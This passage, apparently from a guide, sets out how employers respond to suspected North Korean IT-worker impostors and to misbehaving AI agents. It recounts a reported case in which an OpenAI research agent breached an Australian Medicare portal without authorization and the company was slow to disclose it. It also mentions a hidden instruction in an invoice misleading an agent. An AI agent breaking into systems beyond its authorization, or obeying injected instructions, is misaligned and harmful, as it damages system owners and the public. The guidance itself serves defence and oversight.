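Delay is risky because some impostors act quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean IT Workers Holding Data Hostage for Extortion, FBI Warns* reports that in July 2024 the security company KnowBe4 hired a North Korean who used a valid but stolen American identity and immediately attempted an attack from inside. Delay also weakens the employer's legal position, since wages it pays after it has good reason to suspect a worker is sanctioned are harder to excuse than earlier ones.

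For most employers, a few days of quiet investigation with reduced access is a sensible compromise. If serious damage is under way, the team should cut off all access immediately, even though it may lose some evidence.

### Recovering the laptop and checking the work

The employer can send a prepaid box for the laptop or ask the worker to hand it in at an office. Staff shouldn't go to a suspected laptop farm to collect it, because the FBI has seen these workers threaten physical violence to demand payment. Once the laptop is back, an investigator should copy its disk before anyone wipes or reissues it.

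Meanwhile, the group looks for other accounts with the same bank details, phone number, delivery address or IP address, and for people the worker recommended. The FBI advises comparing payment accounts across employees, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. A match is only an indicator, because married couples may share a bank account and flatmates may share an internet connection.

Engineers should also review the worker's code changes, starting with payments, logins and the scripts that build and release software, and look for new user accounts, scheduled jobs and remote-access programs that would let the worker back in. They should replace every password and key the account could read, even if the logs contain no sign of theft. The FBI warns that these workers copy company code to their own profiles on sites such as GitHub, but adds that the practice is "not uncommon among software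 developers", so a copy doesn't prove that the worker is an impostor.

The impostor may also apply again. Welling and colleagues advise taking extra care with applications for the newly vacant job, because a former worker knows exactly which skills and tools to list on the new résumé.

### Wages already paid and the duty to report

American sanctions generally prohibit payments to North Korean workers. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) applies strict liability, so it can impose a civil penalty on an employer that did not know whom it was paying, though that ignorance can reduce the penalty. A criminal conviction requires a wilful violation. The UK has also applied strict liability to civil sanctions penalties since 2022.

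As of June 2026, US authorities had not acted against a deceived employer, and prosecutors have described such companies as victims. If they do act, according to Fisch and colleagues, OFAC could issue anything from a warning letter to a fine, and the Justice Department could bring charges or agree to defer a prosecution.

Voluntary disclosure can reduce the penalty considerably. Suppose a company paid an impostor $5,000 a month for eleven months, and OFAC doesn't consider the case egregious. Under OFAC's guidelines, the starting penalty for each payment of that size is $10,000, or $110,000 in total. If the company disclosed the payments voluntarily, the starting penalty is half of the $55,000 it paid, or $27,500. OFAC then adjusts the figure for factors such as the company's compliance programme and cooperation.

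OFAC generally treats a disclosure as voluntary only if it arrives no later than when a government agency discovers the violation. A company that learns about its impostor from the police may already be too late to qualify. The FBI's Denver office, for example, has published a form to find possible victims of one such scheme. The lawyer should therefore prepare the disclosure to OFAC and the report to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center together. The FBI wants that report immediately, so the company shouldn't delay it for weeks to polish the disclosure.

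State law may require the employer to pay wages still owed within days of dismissal, while sanctions law may forbid it. Welling and colleagues recommend taking legal advice before paying anything after the discovery, and considering a blocked or escrow account, where no one can get at the money. These precautions apply only if the evidence points to a sanctioned person. If the worker turns out to be an American who secretly hired a freelancer in Poland, sanctions on North Korea are no reason to withhold the pay.

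The company needs to tell customers about the case if the impostor could open their data or change software they use. Contracts and data-breach laws often set deadlines for notice, and under the GDPR a company normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data. The first notice can separate what the company has confirmed, such as which files the account opened, from what it only suspects.

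### Extortion after dismissal

In October 2024, the security firm Secureworks described an early case in which a contractor copied a company's data soon after he got access and drew a salary for about four months. After the company dismissed him for poor performance, it received emails containing some of the stolen data and demanding a six-figure sum in cryptocurrency, with a threat to publish or sell the rest. The company has not disclosed whether it paid.

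The company had dismissed him as a weak performer, so it probably had little reason to check what he had taken. An employer that already suspects an impostor can, before dismissing the worker, save records showing which files the account opened. If the worker later attempts blackmail with samples of stolen data, the employer can compare them with those records and warn the affected customers. The threat may be real, since the FBI says some workers have published companies' code.

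Paying the blackmailer is risky even when the data is valuable. The payment may violate sanctions, this time with the company's knowledge, and nobody can check that the blackmailer has deleted every copy. Welling and colleagues warn that the demand may also arrive as a request for severance pay, which a payroll clerk might treat as routine, so all payments to the former worker should go through the response group. The group should keep the messages, report them to the FBI, and call the local police if anyone threatens violence.

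### A worker who may be innocent

Until the identity check is finished, the employer should act as if the worker may well be honest. If it suspends the worker on full pay, it should tell colleagues only that the worker is away, let the worker bring a companion to any meeting, and set a date for a decision.

Reports to outsiders need the same care. A company can tell the FBI that an account used a KVM-over-IP device and two names without claiming that the worker is North Korean, which it usually can't know. It shouldn't pass the worker's name informally to other employers, who may then reject the person without saying why.

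Some investigations will uncover a different offence, such as a secret move abroad. The employer should deal with that under its rules on remote work and close the impostor case. If the evidence stays inconclusive, the employer should restore the worker's access and leave nothing against them on their record. The duties to pay lost wages, correct the file and hear an appeal apply here too.

### The person whose identity was stolen

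Microsoft advises checking whether the worker's name, date of birth and social security number belong to a real person. If they do, the employer should warn that person once the police confirm that doing so won't harm the investigation. The contact details on file probably lead to the impostor or a facilitator, so the employer has to find the real person's address independently.

The victim's most immediate problem may be a tax demand. The employer has reported wages under the victim's name, and the tax authority may expect the victim to pay tax on those wages or may reduce their benefits. The employer should correct its wage reports and what it told background-check companies, and give the victim a letter stating that they never worked there. The victim can lock their identity in E-Verify to prevent further use there.

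The person whose identity was used may be a facilitator who rented it out or a victim who has only just learned of the theft. The employer should leave that question to the police and not accuse the person.

### Stopping a misbehaving agent

With an agent, the employer can cut off access before investigating, because a false alarm only delays the work. The person on duty should revoke the agent's credentials and pause its running tasks at the same time, since a token can keep working after it is revoked. The pause should also cover scheduled jobs and any other agents that the agent has started.

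It is better to pause the agent than to delete it, because deletion can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. The security team should save:

- the instructions, documents and messages the agent received
- each tool call (a request to a program, such as "delete this file"), with its result
- the agent's long-term notes and any written reasoning the developer makes available
- the exact model version, settings and permissions

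Investigators need to run the task repeatedly on dummy data, in a system they have checked is disconnected from the internet. They can easily overlook the model version, but a developer may update or retire a model within weeks, after which the employer can't repeat the test on the same one.

The employer should then find every copy of the agent that uses the same model, instructions or notes, and pause those with similar access. If a hidden instruction in a supplier's invoice misled one copy, another may be reading the same invoice.

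Reversing the agent's actions can be harder than stopping it. Engineers can restore a deleted table from a backup, but they have to keep the legitimate changes that people have made since. A bank may be able to recall a payment if someone reports it quickly. Nobody can unsend an email, so the recipients need a correction. A person should direct this work, using tools the agent can't control. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports a similar point about containment from Aviv Nahum, co-founder of Above Security, who says an agent shouldn't be responsible for containing itself.

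Finally, the employer should notify everyone the agent may have harmed and the model's developer, who may find the same fault affecting other customers. The employer should remove its confidential files from the report to the developer, who doesn't need them.

### What the Medicare delay shows about notification

OpenAI's breach of the Medicare statistics portal shows how long an organisation can remain unaware of what an agent has done to it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to the Australian parliament. The breach took place early on 19 June in Australia, still 18 June in the United States.

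| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

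OpenAI needed up to 54 days to find the breach, in a review that covered billions of training and test runs. The 29 days it then waited before telling the government are harder to justify. OpenAI said it wanted to give a full account, but later acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. According to its email, the agent had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password. Anyone else who found the flaw during those 29 days could have done the same, and the agency that could fix it didn't know it existed.

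OpenAI also sent the notice to the wrong place, an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk* says the agency's reporting policy covers weaknesses in its systems and excludes unlawful activity. Staff checked the inbox once a day and found the email almost 36 hours later. A company whose agent has broken into someone's system should telephone that system's security team, describe the event as an intrusion, and give the time, the addresses the agent used and the files it touched. The company can send missing details later.

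Associated Press' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that Albanese complained the company took too long. OpenAI admitted to Australian lawmakers on 6 October that it had botched its response, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). The company now blocks live internet access in the research systems involved and says its current monitoring would have alerted staff to the agent's activity.

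When disclosure is voluntary, the company with the most to lose from publicity decides when to disclose. On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary disclosure process and came with six incident reports. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that the framework included a new way to report safety problems internally. The public still didn't learn about the Medicare breach until Albanese announced it a week later.

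A legal duty would help, but only if somebody enforces it. Services Australia must report serious breaches of personal data to the privacy regulator, but an audit covered by iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that it reported 117 of 165 such breaches 50 or more days after learning of them. A useful law would therefore set a short deadline for a first, incomplete notice and penalise those who miss it. The Australian government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Until such a duty exists, an employer can write a notice deadline into its contracts with AI suppliers and promise its own customers the same deadline.

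### The two procedures compared

| | Suspected impostor | Misbehaving agent |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Save records quietly | Revoke credentials and pause tasks |
| When to cut all access | After a failed identity check, or at once if serious damage is likely | Immediately |
| Cost of a false alarm | An honest person's income and reputation | Delayed work |
| What to search for next | Linked accounts, referrals and shared bank details | Copies with the same model, instructions or notes |
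| Whom to notify | Police, the sanctions authority, affected customers and the identity-theft victim | The developer and everyone the agent may have harmed |
| Who is accountable | The impostor and any knowing facilitator for the fraud; the employer for sanctions compliance, customers' data and fair treatment | The agent's named owner within the company; the company towards those harmed; the developer for faults in the model, as far as law and contract allow |
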